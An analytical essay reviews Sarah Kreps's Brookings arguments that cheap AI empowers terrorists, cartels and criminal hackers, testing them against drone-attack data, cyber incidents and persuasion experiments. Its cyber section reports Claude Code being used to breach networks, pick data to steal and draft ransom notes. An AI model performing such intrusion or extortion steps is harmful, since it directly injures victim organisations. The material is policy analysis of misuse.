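# Sarah Kreps's Brookings writing on artificial intelligence in the hands of nonstate actors

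## What did Kreps write for Brookings, and what is the core of her argument?

*Democratizing harm* is a report by Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) by terrorists, militias, drug cartels and criminal hackers. The Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation in Washington, published it in November 2021. Kreps argues that cheap commercial AI gives such groups abilities that only well-funded states, and groups working for them, had a few years earlier. She applies this argument to weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation (false or misleading content spread to deceive). She rejects outright bans as unenforceable. Instead, she wants manufacturers to build limits into their products, states to uphold norms of human control, and governments to invest in science.

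Kreps studied war before she wrote about artificial intelligence. According to Brookings, where she is a nonresident senior fellow, she was an active-duty officer in the US Air Force from 1999 to 2003 and later spent a year as a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. Two of her five books are about drones: *Drone Warfare* (2014, with John Kaag) and *Drones: What Everyone Needs to Know* (2016). In a third, *Social Media and International Relations* (2020), she argues that new media help autocracies stay in power at home and meddle in the politics of democracies.

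Kreps first wrote *The role of technology in online misinformation* (2020) for Brookings, after the foreign interference in the 2016 US election. It covers the use of personal data to tailor messages and of text-prediction tools to write them. *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reports three experiments on whether people find AI-written news stories credible. The 2021 Brookings report, *Democratizing harm*, is broader and shifts the focus from states to nonstate actors. Kreps wrote it at Chris Meserole's invitation, with research assistance from Richard Li.

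### What she means by "nonstate actor" and "AI"

Kreps defines a nonstate actor as anyone not tied directly to a government. That includes companies, newspapers and relief organisations, so she narrows it to those who might do harm. These range from lone attackers and hackers, to loose collectives such as the hacking group Anonymous, to structured organisations with political aims, including insurgencies, terrorist groups and militias.

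Kreps's account of AI reflects when she wrote it. She defines AI as a machine's ability to learn from experience, adjust to new inputs and perform humanlike tasks. She distinguishes narrow AI, which performs specific and limited tasks, from strong AI, which would reason and plan across all kinds of tasks and which she calls speculative. Her examples of narrow AI are the voice assistants Alexa and Siri and the Roomba robot vacuum, which can map a room and remember an efficient route but would never think to put a dirty dish in the dishwasher. Five years later, *AI risks from non-state actors* (Chan, O'Hanlon and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays by American and Chinese contributors, starts from much more capable AI. Chan writes that for a few hundred dollars, anyone can use a model that performs at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad and programs better than all but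 the best humans.

Someone who wants to misuse a narrow system must find or build one for the task, which takes skill. A general model supplies some of that skill, so Kreps's claim about falling barriers is easier to defend for the models of 2026 than for the products available when she wrote.

### The argument, step by step

Kreps does not number her premises, but they run roughly as follows.

1. Companies and universities, more than governments, drive the development of AI, and commercial development lowers its cost.
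2. Some AI algorithms are open source, so that many kinds of people can obtain and adapt them.
3. AI takes less capital than missiles or military bases, and less specialist knowledge than nuclear weapons.
4. Nonstate actors are short of resources. AI multiplies the effect of what they have, so they stand to gain most from it.
5. The barriers to entry (the money, skill and equipment someone needs before using a capability at all) therefore fall, and the balance between states and nonstate actors shifts.

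Kreps supports the first premise with figures. Self-driving vehicles alone had drawn about $7.7 billion, a tenth of global investment in AI, while the US defence sector expected to spend $4 billion on AI research and development in 2020. On price, she cites a steep fall in the cost of having a model classify 10,000 images with more than 93% accuracy. That is the cost of running a finished system, which is far less than the cost of making one. The political scientist Michael Horowitz had already drawn this distinction in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He explained that training an advanced algorithm takes a great deal of computing hardware, but the trained algorithm is software, which needs much less power to run and spreads more easily. Kreps's evidence therefore fits groups that use other people's AI, which is all her argument requires,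 but it is little guide to groups building their own.

The 2021 paper gives the second premise one sentence. That premise has become more important since then because developers now release large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in a form that others can alter. Brookings' *The implications of the AI boom for nonstate armed actors* (2024) gives the example of GPT-J, an open alternative to the model underlying ChatGPT. A company that keeps its model closed can at least try to make it refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the technical means can retrain an open model for malicious use.

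Kreps describes two ways a nonstate group could get AI. It can buy a commercial product, or adapt one using freely available software and instructions. If the AI was developed by a military for its own use, the group has to steal it or get it through a relationship with a state that produces it. The distinction comes from Horowitz, who was writing about competition between states. He argued that technologies with a commercial market spread quickly because profit gives companies everywhere a reason to copy them, while purely military technologies such as stealth spread slowly. He left open which pattern military AI would follow, and thought some of the most important uses, such as software that coordinates a whole battle, might have no civilian counterpart.

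Kreps supports the commercial route much better than the second route, for which her example is an odd fit. She points to cooperation between China and Russia, where the Chinese company Huawei set up a research institute in 2017 and an AI laboratory in 2020, and infers that the resulting products could reach nonstate actors through exports or black markets. But she describes that collaboration as commercial and names no group that obtained anything from it.

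### Does a multiplier favour the weak?

Kreps also takes from Horowitz the comparison of AI to electricity or the combustion engine. On this view, AI is an enabling technology that improves many other tools, not a weapon itself. Drones, phishing emails and propaganda campaigns can all exist without AI, but Kreps argues that it makes each of them more effective, which she calls a multiplier effect.

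The fourth premise has a problem here, because a multiplier adds more to the side that already has more. If AI doubles everyone's capability, an army with a hundred units gains a hundred and a militia with one unit gains one, so the gap between them widens even though the ratio stays the same. Horowitz saw this possibility among states, where high-end AI may help the rich get richer if computing stays expensive.

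For the balance to move towards the militia, AI would have to help it proportionally more than it helps the army, supply a skill the militia lacked altogether, or give it methods that cost the army far more to counter than they cost the militia to use. Kreps means this last case when she writes of an asymmetric advantage, but she touches on all three. She writes that AI lets nonstate actors overcome their disadvantages in resources and expertise, and one of her examples is that it turns sniping from a high-skill task into a mundane one. The claim that AI substitutes for scarce skill seems the version of the premise most worth defending. It still has to be checked task by task, since AI may replace a marksman's skill without helping a smuggler.

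Horowitz's article gives another reason to doubt that access to AI brings power. Its main lesson is that using a technology well matters more than possessing it. In the mid-19th century every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them. The Soviet Union spent decades trying to master aircraft-carrier warfare and failed. A group that downloads a capable model is like those other European armies in that it has the technology, but what it can do with it is still an open question.

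This is partly consistent with Kreps's argument, because bureaucracy causes much of the delay in armies. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) argues that early laser-guided bombs stayed in limited use for years after they were technically viable because of long testing cycles, disputes between services and slow changes of doctrine. An insurgent group has no rival services or prestigious fighter-pilot corps to placate, but it may well be short of engineers and of safe places to practise. I see no general reason to expect the advantage to outweigh the shortages, or the reverse.

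### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Kreps opens by writing that past proliferation problems, such as nuclear weapons, "were comparatively easy". Building a bomb takes a lot of money, natural resources and scientific expertise, and the powerful states that hold the technology have strong incentives to keep others from getting it. She writes that AI technologies "present a much greater threat" because they are easier to acquire and could give nonstate actors asymmetric advantages over states.

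The contrast with nuclear technology is sound as a point about control. Zheng Lefeng, a contributor to Chan and colleagues' collection, credits three things with keeping nuclear weapons from nonstate actors: strict controls on materials and technology, legal duties that made governments police their own firms and institutions, and agreement among the major powers that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. Running a finished AI model requires no rare material that inspectors could track. Michael O'Hanlon, in the same collection, notes that computers also lack the large, distinctive physical sites that make arms control simpler. Building the strongest models more closely resembles nuclear technology, since the most powerful computing clusters are concentrated in the United States and China.

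As a point about harm, it does not work. That a thing is easier to get does not make it a greater threat. A formula in the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* helps to separate the two claims:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the actors, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses they can exploit, and consequence covers the resulting damage. Ease of acquisition affects only threat. If an AI-enabled attack were a thousand times more likely than a nuclear one but did one hundred-thousandth of the damage, and vulnerability were equal, the risk from AI would be a hundred times smaller. Those numbers are invented, but Kreps does not estimate how the damage would compare. The Islamic State drone attacks whose casualties she reports were small. One in 2016 killed two Kurdish fighters and wounded French soldiers, and one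 in 2017 injured three people.

Kreps could reply that her concern is many cheap attacks, which may wear a state down, rather than a single catastrophe. A state can lose control of territory without losing a city. War on the Rocks (2026) makes a similar argument: "Advanced violence is democratizing". It says AI will let ever-smaller groups use targeted force from a distance, which will change security in ways that are crucial, though less dramatic than superintelligence or a new biological weapon. That seems right about what is at stake in most of Kreps's cases, and it requires no comparison with nuclear weapons.

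The comparison would also look different if Kreps had included biological or chemical weapons, which fall outside her three fields. With these weapons, a lower barrier to entry could lead to mass casualties, so both the first and last terms of the formula would be large. By 2026, Chan had singled out biological weapons as a particularly concerning case (Chan and colleagues), and AI companies had publicly committed to reducing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, TIME reports. The claim of a "much greater threat" would be strongest if it were argued for these weapons.

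### The restatement of 2022

On 1 February 2022 Kreps returned to the thesis with Richard Li, her research assistant on the report. Their commentary, *Cascading chaos* (2022), appeared in *Nonstate armed actors and illicit economies in 2022*, a yearly Brookings briefing on armed groups and criminal markets. It keeps the two routes of acquisition, the electricity comparison and the three fields. It also keeps a more careful version of the nuclear comparison, describing AI as easier to obtain and harder to regulate than nuclear weapons, but no longer as a much greater threat.

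Kreps and Li open with a warning from Paul Nakasone, then head of the US Army's cyber command, about AI-enabled battlefield technology in the hands of nonstate actors, and say "That day is here". They date the warning to November 2018, but Nakasone spoke on 7 November 2017, as C4ISRNET (2017) reported and as Kreps had written in her own report. He was discussing computer networks rather than predicting what would happen on the battlefield. He wondered what would follow if machines could find and exploit weaknesses without people, and said that "perhaps even a non-nation state" might use such technology.

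The commentary's more important contribution is Kreps and Li's claim that, in all three fields, AI is "not creating but amplifying and accelerating the threat". They write that drones were already spreading and "did not need AI". They also shift the emphasis from automated weapons, which Kreps had introduced in 2021 as the first and most prominent application, to disinformation, where they say AI can "most amplify baseline harm". They argue that human labour had been the bottleneck, because deceiving a foreign public takes a large amount of text that is not plagiarised and does not read like the work of a non-native speaker. A language model can write that text. They are less specific about what was missing for drones before AI.

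The phrase "baseline harm" anticipates what later writers call uplift, the harm an actor can do with AI beyond what the same actor could do without it. Qi Haotian, in Chan and colleagues, puts uplift first among the dimensions of the risk. By that standard, a count of drone attacks or ransomware payments is evidence about AI only when someone can say what the attackers would have managed without it.

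## Do AI-enabled drones and weapons give nonstate actors new power?

Cheap drones have given armed groups real military power since about 2016, but there is little evidence that AI had much to do with it. Readers can easily miss this because writers call quite different machines "autonomous."

A person flies a remote-controlled drone, watches its camera and decides when to strike. A semi-autonomous weapon can move or search by itself while a person decides whether to attack. Kreps gives the example of a surveillance drone that follows a programmed route to learn a suspect's habits and leaves the decision to a human. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Kreps wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet deployed a fully autonomous drone.

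In practice, a system can meet the definition of semi-autonomy above and still leave humans almost no part in the decision. Feldstein (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War*, describes Lavender, an Israeli program that proposed suspected militants as targets in Gaza. Officers had as little as twenty seconds to approve each target, and the program was wrong in roughly a tenth of cases.

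### What AI would add, and why it is hard

Kreps expects AI to help nonstate groups in three ways. Target recognition would let a drone pick out a particular person, or members of an ethnic group, from a crowd. Coordination would let many drones overwhelm air defences as a swarm, with each drone running an algorithm that learns its surroundings and the movements of the others. AI would also turn skilled tasks, such as sniping, into routine ones.

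Kreps acknowledges that distinguishing combatants from civilians is difficult. Developers would train a model on labeled examples of each, but the model can still mistake a civilian for a combatant (a false positive) or a combatant for a civilian (a false negative). Kreps calls the false positive more controversial because a machine then kills an innocent person.

A simple calculation supports Kreps's worry more strongly than her own argument does. If ten of the 1,000 people in a market are fighters, and a model classifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians correctly, it will flag nine or ten fighters and about fifty civilians. Roughly five in six of the people it marks for attack are then civilians. These figures are invented, but where fighters are rare, even a fairly accurate model will flag mostly civilians.

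Perfect recognition would not solve the problem either. Under international humanitarian law, civilian casualties must not be excessive compared with the military gain from the attack, but the law sets no number for what counts as excessive. Kreps imagines a drone that has correctly identified a man putting on a suicide vest when a young girl walks up to him. A programmer could tell the drone to call off any strike when a child is within 25 metres, but that rule might be wrong if the child is armed or the man is about to attack a school. Kreps concludes that nobody can program every circumstance in advance.

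This argument is stronger against hand-written rules than against the trained models she has just described, which do not need a rule for each scenario. But a trained model would still need examples with agreed right answers, and people often disagree about what is proportionate.

These obstacles matter most to an army that intends to obey the law. A group willing to kill civilians can ignore proportionality and tolerate many false positives.

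### The cases Kreps had in 2021

Kreps takes her main count from Haugstvedt and Jacobsen's *Taking Fourth-Generation Warfare to the Skies* (2020), which used open sources to count 440 armed drone attacks by nonstate actors. Of these, 433 took place in the Middle East and North Africa. She does not mention the paper's findings that the groups preferred hard targets, such as military positions, to soft ones and that their drone attacks had not yet caused mass casualties.

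Her best case is Islamic State's defence of Mosul. Pomerleau (2018), in *How $650 drones are creating problems in Iraq and Syria*, quotes the strategist Peter Singer's figure of more than 300 drone missions in one month, about a third of them armed. The group had no air force and was buying small quadcopters for around $650. An officer in US Army special operations said that troops back from Syria felt they did not own the airspace below 3,500 feet.

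Kreps compares the $650 with a cost of $22,000 for a US armed drone, but the second figure is wrong. In Pomerleau's article, $22,000 is the price a US general gave for the most expensive drone on Amazon, and Pomerleau adds that the Predator and the Reaper cost significantly more. Feldstein puts the loss of two dozen Reapers in the 2026 Iran war at more than $700 million, or about $29 million each. That is about 45,000 times the $650, while Kreps's figures imply 34 times. The correction helps her argument about cost, although a quadcopter with a grenade can do only a small part of what a Reaper does.

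Her claim is about AI in nonstate hands, however, so each case has to pass two tests.

| Case in Kreps's report | Was the actor nonstate? | Was AI shown to matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State quadcopters, Iraq and Syria, 2016–17 | Yes | No |
| Drone attack on the Iraqi prime minister's home, 2021 | Probably; the suspects were paramilitaries | No |
| Hamas underwater drones, 2021 | Yes | No; GPS guided them |
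| Drug cartels' drones | Yes | No; Kreps describes possible uses only |
| Kargu-2 drone, Libya, 2020 | No; forces of the UN-backed government | Unclear |
| Killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran, 2020 | No; apparently Israel | Yes, though a person fired |

No case passes both tests. The first four support the claim that cheap uncrewed weapons are spreading to nonstate groups. In the attack on Prime Minister Mustafa al-Kadhimi, a drone carrying explosives reached his residence and injured seven security officers, which is alarming whether a person or software was steering it. Kreps calls the Hamas vehicles autonomous, but a vehicle can follow GPS to a fixed point without recognising anything. She says cartels could use AI to study patrol patterns in surveillance footage or pick out border agents as targets, but she does not say that any cartel has done so.

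The Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made quadcopter, has attracted the most attention because it might have been the first autonomous weapon to kill someone. It can fly in manual or autonomous mode. Forces of Libya's Government of National Accord used it in March 2020 against the rival army of Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel wrote that the weapons "were programmed to attack targets" without a data link to an operator. This describes what the drone could do, but Kreps acknowledges that the panel's report is ambiguous on whether it fired in autonomous mode. ADF Magazine, a periodical on African security, also calls the UN evidence inconclusive.

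Kreps also concedes that the Libyan government was "not technically a nonstate actor", but she says the episode "proves nonstate actors are likely interested" in such weapons. It doesn't prove that, because Turkey, a state with its own arms industry, supplied the drones and sent soldiers to help an internationally backed government. The case does show that a weak force can get such a weapon if it has a strong ally.

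AI played a clearer part in the killing of Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who led Iran's nuclear weapons work. According to the account Kreps uses, Israeli agents smuggled a machine gun and a robotic mount into Iran, and a distant operator fired it. Software corrected for the delay between operator and gun, and facial recognition helped identify Fakhrizadeh. His wife, sitting beside him, survived. The operation also depended on getting the equipment into Iran and knowing the movements of a convoy that kept changing its routes. AI took over some of the marksman's work, as Kreps says it can, but a group without an intelligence service would still have lacked most of what the killing required.

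### Armed drones since 2021

Kreps has turned out to be right about the spread of drones. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today* (2025), a review by an organisation that tracks political violence, counts 469 nonstate armed groups that had used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years. Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025. A militia that dropped one grenade counts the same as a group with hundreds of attacks, so the figure shows how widely drones have spread but little about their effect.

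*Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) extends the earlier count to 1,122 attacks between 2006 and 2023. About half reached their targets, and defenders intercepted 37%, up from 21% in the 2020 study. The attacks with known death tolls killed 494 people. Two of these attacks, which also involved missiles, account for at least 200 of the deaths. The rest averaged roughly one death for every two attacks.

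Haugstvedt's dataset shows no sign that any group had achieved a swarm in Kreps's sense, which takes more than launching several drones together. Groups used a single drone in 79% of the attacks. The two largest attacks, both by the Houthi movement in Yemen, involved 17 and 14 drones, and defenders reportedly shot down all of them.

Such counts are best read as minimums. Singer's figure implies about a hundred armed missions over Mosul in one month, whereas Haugstvedt found 257 attacks by Islamic State in the whole period. The Guardian reports that ACLED counted 149 drone attacks in Colombia in 2025, while the defence ministry counted 333.

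State support is part of the explanation, along with cheap commercial technology. Groups with ties to Iran, including the Houthis, Hamas and Hezbollah, carried out 53.9% of the attacks in Haugstvedt's data, with 431 by the Houthis alone. Feldstein describes Iran as a leading supplier of lethal drone technology to its allied militias. Iran's Shahed-136 costs between $20,000 and $50,000 to make, which is cheap for a state but far more than the price of a hobby quadcopter. For drones, at least, Iran would have been a much better example than Huawei of Kreps's second route, help from a state.

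State support also makes the label "nonstate" hard to apply. Kreps attributes the 2019 drone attack on Saudi oil installations to Iran, while Feldstein attributes it to the Houthis, using Iranian drones. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) reports that drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025. The army's drones came from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, and its paramilitary enemy got its own through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates. Groups that have learned from a state can also teach others. ADF Magazine reports that the Houthis are helping al-Shabaab and Islamic State's branch in Somalia develop drones.

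Drone attacks in the Sahel are closer to what Kreps had in mind. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports unpublished ACLED data showing that JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, carried out 187 drone attacks between 2023 and mid-November 2026. Including attacks by the separatist Azawad Liberation Front and its predecessors, the total is 235 across four countries. The drones cost a few hundred dollars each and threaten aircraft and fuel depots worth millions, and governments that once controlled the air with jets and helicopters no longer do. This is an asymmetric advantage in Kreps's sense, though human pilots flew the drones by remote control.

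### Has anyone used autonomous targeting?

A state has probably already killed people with a fully AI-guided drone. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, summarises New York Times reporting that AI guided the drone throughout. According to a Norwegian account of the same reporting, Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, Ukrainian investigators believe that Russian forces programmed a petrol station as the approximate target, and that on arrival the software looked for objects such as propane tanks and steered towards them without a pilot.

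If they are right, Kreps's statement that no one had deployed such a drone is out of date. Much of the case rests on an Nvidia computing module found in the wreckage of the drone, which missed its target. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher in Washington, calls the module the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI, a weaker claim than saying this drone chose its own target.

There is still no confirmed case of a nonstate group doing the same. One could have gone unrecognized, since Kreps points out that a drone with two modes looks the same in both, and Haugstvedt's dataset does not record how drones found their targets. But ADF Magazine still treats autonomous attacks in Africa as a future worry, and even writers who expect terrorists to use autonomous weapons describe this as something yet to happen.

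Meanwhile, the strongest armed forces have gained most visibly from AI on the battlefield, as one would expect if AI multiplies existing strength. Feldstein reports that by 2020, 20 soldiers using Maven, an AI-assisted system, could handle a volume of targeting work that had once required 2,000 people in the US military. On the first day of the Iran war, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets.

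### Fishman: a crude weapon may be good enough

Brian Fishman's War on the Rocks article on the democratising of advanced violence, *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026), explains why terrorists might adopt autonomous weapons before the technology meets an army's standards. The weapons may hit the wrong target, a failure wastes an expensive system, and killing the wrong people has political and moral consequences. Fishman argues that these drawbacks restrain states more than terrorists, who often attack civilians anyway and use cheap munitions.

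Terrorists therefore do not need the best models. Fishman thinks open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, can already make crude visual distinctions on simple hardware. He doubts they would change much on the front line in Ukraine, where soldiers hide and use countermeasures, but says they could be disastrous if used against unprotected civilians. He compares this to programming, where AI has enabled people who are not engineers to build software.

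Fishman admits that this has not happened yet. In 2007 he and his colleagues at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center wondered why al-Qaeda was so slow to take up social media, and three years later the group was using it in earnest. He expects autonomous or semi-autonomous attacks "within the next few years". He also discloses a commercial interest in AI safety policy, since he co-founded Cinder, which provides safety infrastructure to AI developers. That is a reason to be careful with his forecast, though his premises can be checked separately.

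One of them fits the record poorly. Haugstvedt found that 57.8% of attacks were on hard targets, and he concludes that the groups choose their targets selectively and do not seek mass casualties. Most of these groups were fighting wars against armies, so their choices may be a poor guide to what a terrorist cell in a European city would do, but they have more drone experience than any other nonstate actors.

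There is also a tension in Fishman's argument, because groups that care less about whom they hit have less need for a machine that can tell people apart. Target recognition adds almost nothing for a group willing to kill anyone in a crowd. Autonomy could still let such a group attack without a radio link, or fly more drones at once than it has pilots. Fishman's case would be stronger if it rested on those advantages.

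### Pilots, workshops and smuggling routes

The scholarly objection to all such forecasts is Horowitz's point about armies, that having a technology is not enough. Nonstate drone programmes support this. Combating Terrorism Center (2018) traced Islamic State's drones through a chain of purchases and suppliers, and examined the group's own manufacturing. This system of supply and production was vulnerable. According to Hennigan (2017), in *Islamic State's Drone Operation Faltering, But U.S. Commanders See Broader Danger Ahead*, US air strikes had hobbled the programme by September 2017. If the programme had depended only on $650 quadcopters, the group could have bought more.

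Other research supports this. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* explains that technical and logistical limits at first held most groups back from using drones, and that Hezbollah and Hamas, which had state support and more expertise, led in adopting them. The Institute for Security Studies' *Drones as weapons* links the drones that groups in Africa acquire to outside support, members' know-how and the territory the groups hold, especially transport routes.

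But groups can build this capacity quickly. In JNIM's first recorded drone attack, in September 2023, neither of its two bombs exploded. Its separatist allies say that Ukrainians trained them that year in a 30-day course outside Mali, and they launched their first one-way attack drones about ten months later. Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects accusations that it supports illegal armed groups. UN experts cited by Corey-Boulet and colleagues say that Islamic State has sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its branches in the region. In Myanmar, armed groups progressed rapidly without much central direction. Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026), in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, attribute this progress to commercial parts, open knowledge, informal sharing networks and improvised production.

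Richard Horsey writes in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) that cheap drones played a key part in the resistance's unprecedented victories in Myanmar. Over the following year, the army improved its own drones and its countermeasures with Chinese and Russian support, which reduced the rebels' advantage but did not eliminate it.

For an insurgent group, then, AI removes only one of several constraints. It might replace some of a pilot's training, but it cannot smuggle parts or hold the territory where a workshop stands. And if a month's course is enough to start a drone unit, piloting was not the scarcest skill. Help with training matters more to someone acting alone, who has no unit or trainer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that AI will reinforce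 an existing trend towards violence by such people, while also strengthening the agencies that look for them.

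## Does AI make cyberattacks and disinformation easier for nonstate actors?

AI makes cybercrime easier. By 2025, investigators had documented criminals using it for work that once required a team or a skilled programmer. AI also makes disinformation cheap to produce, but there is much less evidence that the extra material changes what people think. Hackers and propagandists don't need smuggling routes or workshops, so they avoid many of the constraints on an insurgent drone unit.

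### Where AI saves a hacker labour

Kreps writes that nonstate actors carry out most cyberattacks, sometimes on behalf of a state that wants to hide its involvement. Some are terrorists or political activists. Others are criminals who steal data to sell or use ransomware to lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them.

Kreps expects AI to save nonstate attackers work at several steps. Attackers already scan networks for outdated or badly configured systems, and AI could do this faster and more cheaply. Machine learning on large datasets could identify the people who would be easiest to deceive, and AI could also write the messages sent to them. Phishing emails, which trick people into giving away information, often contain stock phrases such as "please see attached" that spam filters and careful readers catch. A language model trained on real phishing emails can avoid those phrases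 and tailor each message to its recipient.

Criminals did all of this before AI, so AI mostly saves them time. That matters a good deal because a failed attempt costs them almost nothing and their income depends largely on how many attempts they make.

Kreps's main example is the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, in which the criminal group DarkSide disrupted fuel supplies to the US East Coast and extorted millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. She does not say that the group used AI, and nobody has shown that it did. Colonial's chief executive told the US Senate that the attackers got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. The attack shows how much damage a nonstate group can do to a powerful state, even without AI.

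### Criminals and states in the developers' reports

Better evidence has since come from the companies that sell AI. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude looked for ways into the networks, helped choose which data to take, used the victims' financial records to set the demands, and drafted the ransom notes. The case closely matches Kreps's account, since Anthropic judged that the work would otherwise have required a team.

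Anthropic also described someone who sold ransomware to other criminals for between $400 and $1,200, and who apparently lacked the skill to make it work without Claude. This is a clearer case of uplift than the extortionist's, who might have managed without Claude given more time or a few partners.

The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was more automated, but Anthropic attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group aimed Claude Code at about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work.

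A criminal may not be able to do what a state-backed group can do by building its own software around a model. But the spies and the extortionist used the same commercial product, which is consistent with Kreps's argument that companies, rather than governments, now drive the technology.

These reports show that misuse happens, but not how common it is. A developer sees only what its own customers do, not what someone does with an open-weight model on a private machine. It also chooses which cases to publish and has a commercial interest in looking both powerful and vigilant. The models have also improved since these reports. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, lists AI systems getting good at hacking their way around the internet among the year's routine news. More is probably possible now than what one extortionist managed in 2025.

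### Do defenders gain as much?

Kreps acknowledges that defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses, but she expects attackers to use it to "stay one step ahead". She gives little reason for expecting attackers to keep that lead. A program that finds flaws is useful to whoever runs it first, and the owner of a system can run it before anyone attacks. In the August 2025 final of a competition held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

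Defenders have more trouble getting patches installed. Once a software company publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes, and every organisation that has not yet installed it is exposed. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expected AI to shorten the time between when a flaw is disclosed and when attackers exploit it. It predicted a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not.

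That seems a better forecast than a general advantage for either side. A large software company may well become safer, while a small hospital with old equipment and no security staff becomes easier to rob. Criminals can choose their victims, so they can profit even if the average system becomes more secure. Better code also would not have helped Colonial, whose weak point was a password.

### Synthetic text and the GPT-2 experiments

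Kreps's argument about disinformation also starts from labour, which she and Li described as a bottleneck in 2022. She and Miles McCain had already written in *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, published by Brookings, that a language model can automate fake news "without requiring an army of human copywriters". A small group could therefore produce as much text as Russia's Internet Research Agency, which employed people to write posts during the 2016 US election.

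Kreps and colleagues tested whether such text was convincing, using GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages in 2019. OpenAI gave them early access, and one of them, Miles Brundage, worked there. GPT-2 is far weaker than anything a propagandist would use today. The experiments used versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

For the first experiment, Kreps and colleagues recruited about 500 people for each size of GPT-2 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read either a New York Times story about the seizure of a North Korean ship or a version that began with one or two of its sentences and continued with text from GPT-2. The researchers used only the most convincing versions. *Not Your Father's Bots*, a Foreign Affairs article by Kreps and McCain reprinted in Majalla, reports that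 in the test of the smallest model, 83% of readers found the real story credible, compared with 72% for the best synthetic version and 58% for the worst. Stories from the medium and large models did about as well as the Times story.

The synthetic stories were not especially good. Most readers found one credible even though it quoted the chairman of a "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee", which does not exist. Readers evidently did not check such details. But every synthetic story opened with genuine Times reporting, which must have made it somewhat more credible.

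A third experiment removed the human selection. About 200 people per model size each read a different story, cleaned up only by a simple program. The smallest model again did clearly worse, and the other two did not detectably differ. This is arguably the more useful result for a propagandist, since choosing the best of 20 drafts by hand takes work.

Kreps and colleagues concluded that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing" machine text from human text. In the first two experiments, however, they asked people whether a story was credible, not who had written it. People could find machine and human stories equally credible and still be able to tell them apart, though equal credibility is what matters to someone spreading disinformation.

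The second experiment tested persuasion on 1,506 participants, using Huffington Post, Associated Press and Fox News stories about migrants heading for the US border. Participants read an original story, a GPT-2 version, or a GPT-2 version with a warning that it might be false or AI-generated. They found stories that suited their politics more credible, but no set of stories changed their views on immigration, so Kreps and colleagues concluded that sounding credible "is not equivalent to persuasion".

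This counts against the stronger parts of Kreps's 2021 argument, that AI lets nonstate actors shape elections and erode support for a war, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The 1,506 people were split into nine groups of about 167 each. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views vary), so it could easily miss a smaller one. GPT-2 was also hard to steer towards a point of view, and its stories about migrants hardly argued for anything, which makes them a poor test of whether AI can persuade.

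### AI that argues back

Newer models are more persuasive in conversation than people are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems competed against human persuaders. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare. AI still moved opinion on policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. It also raised more than three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

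The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could barely tell when their partner was giving them false information.

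Other experiments also found that AI can be persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that the latest models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, told chatbots to argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The chatbots could substantially raise or lower belief in the theories. Corrections afterwards reversed the effect. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

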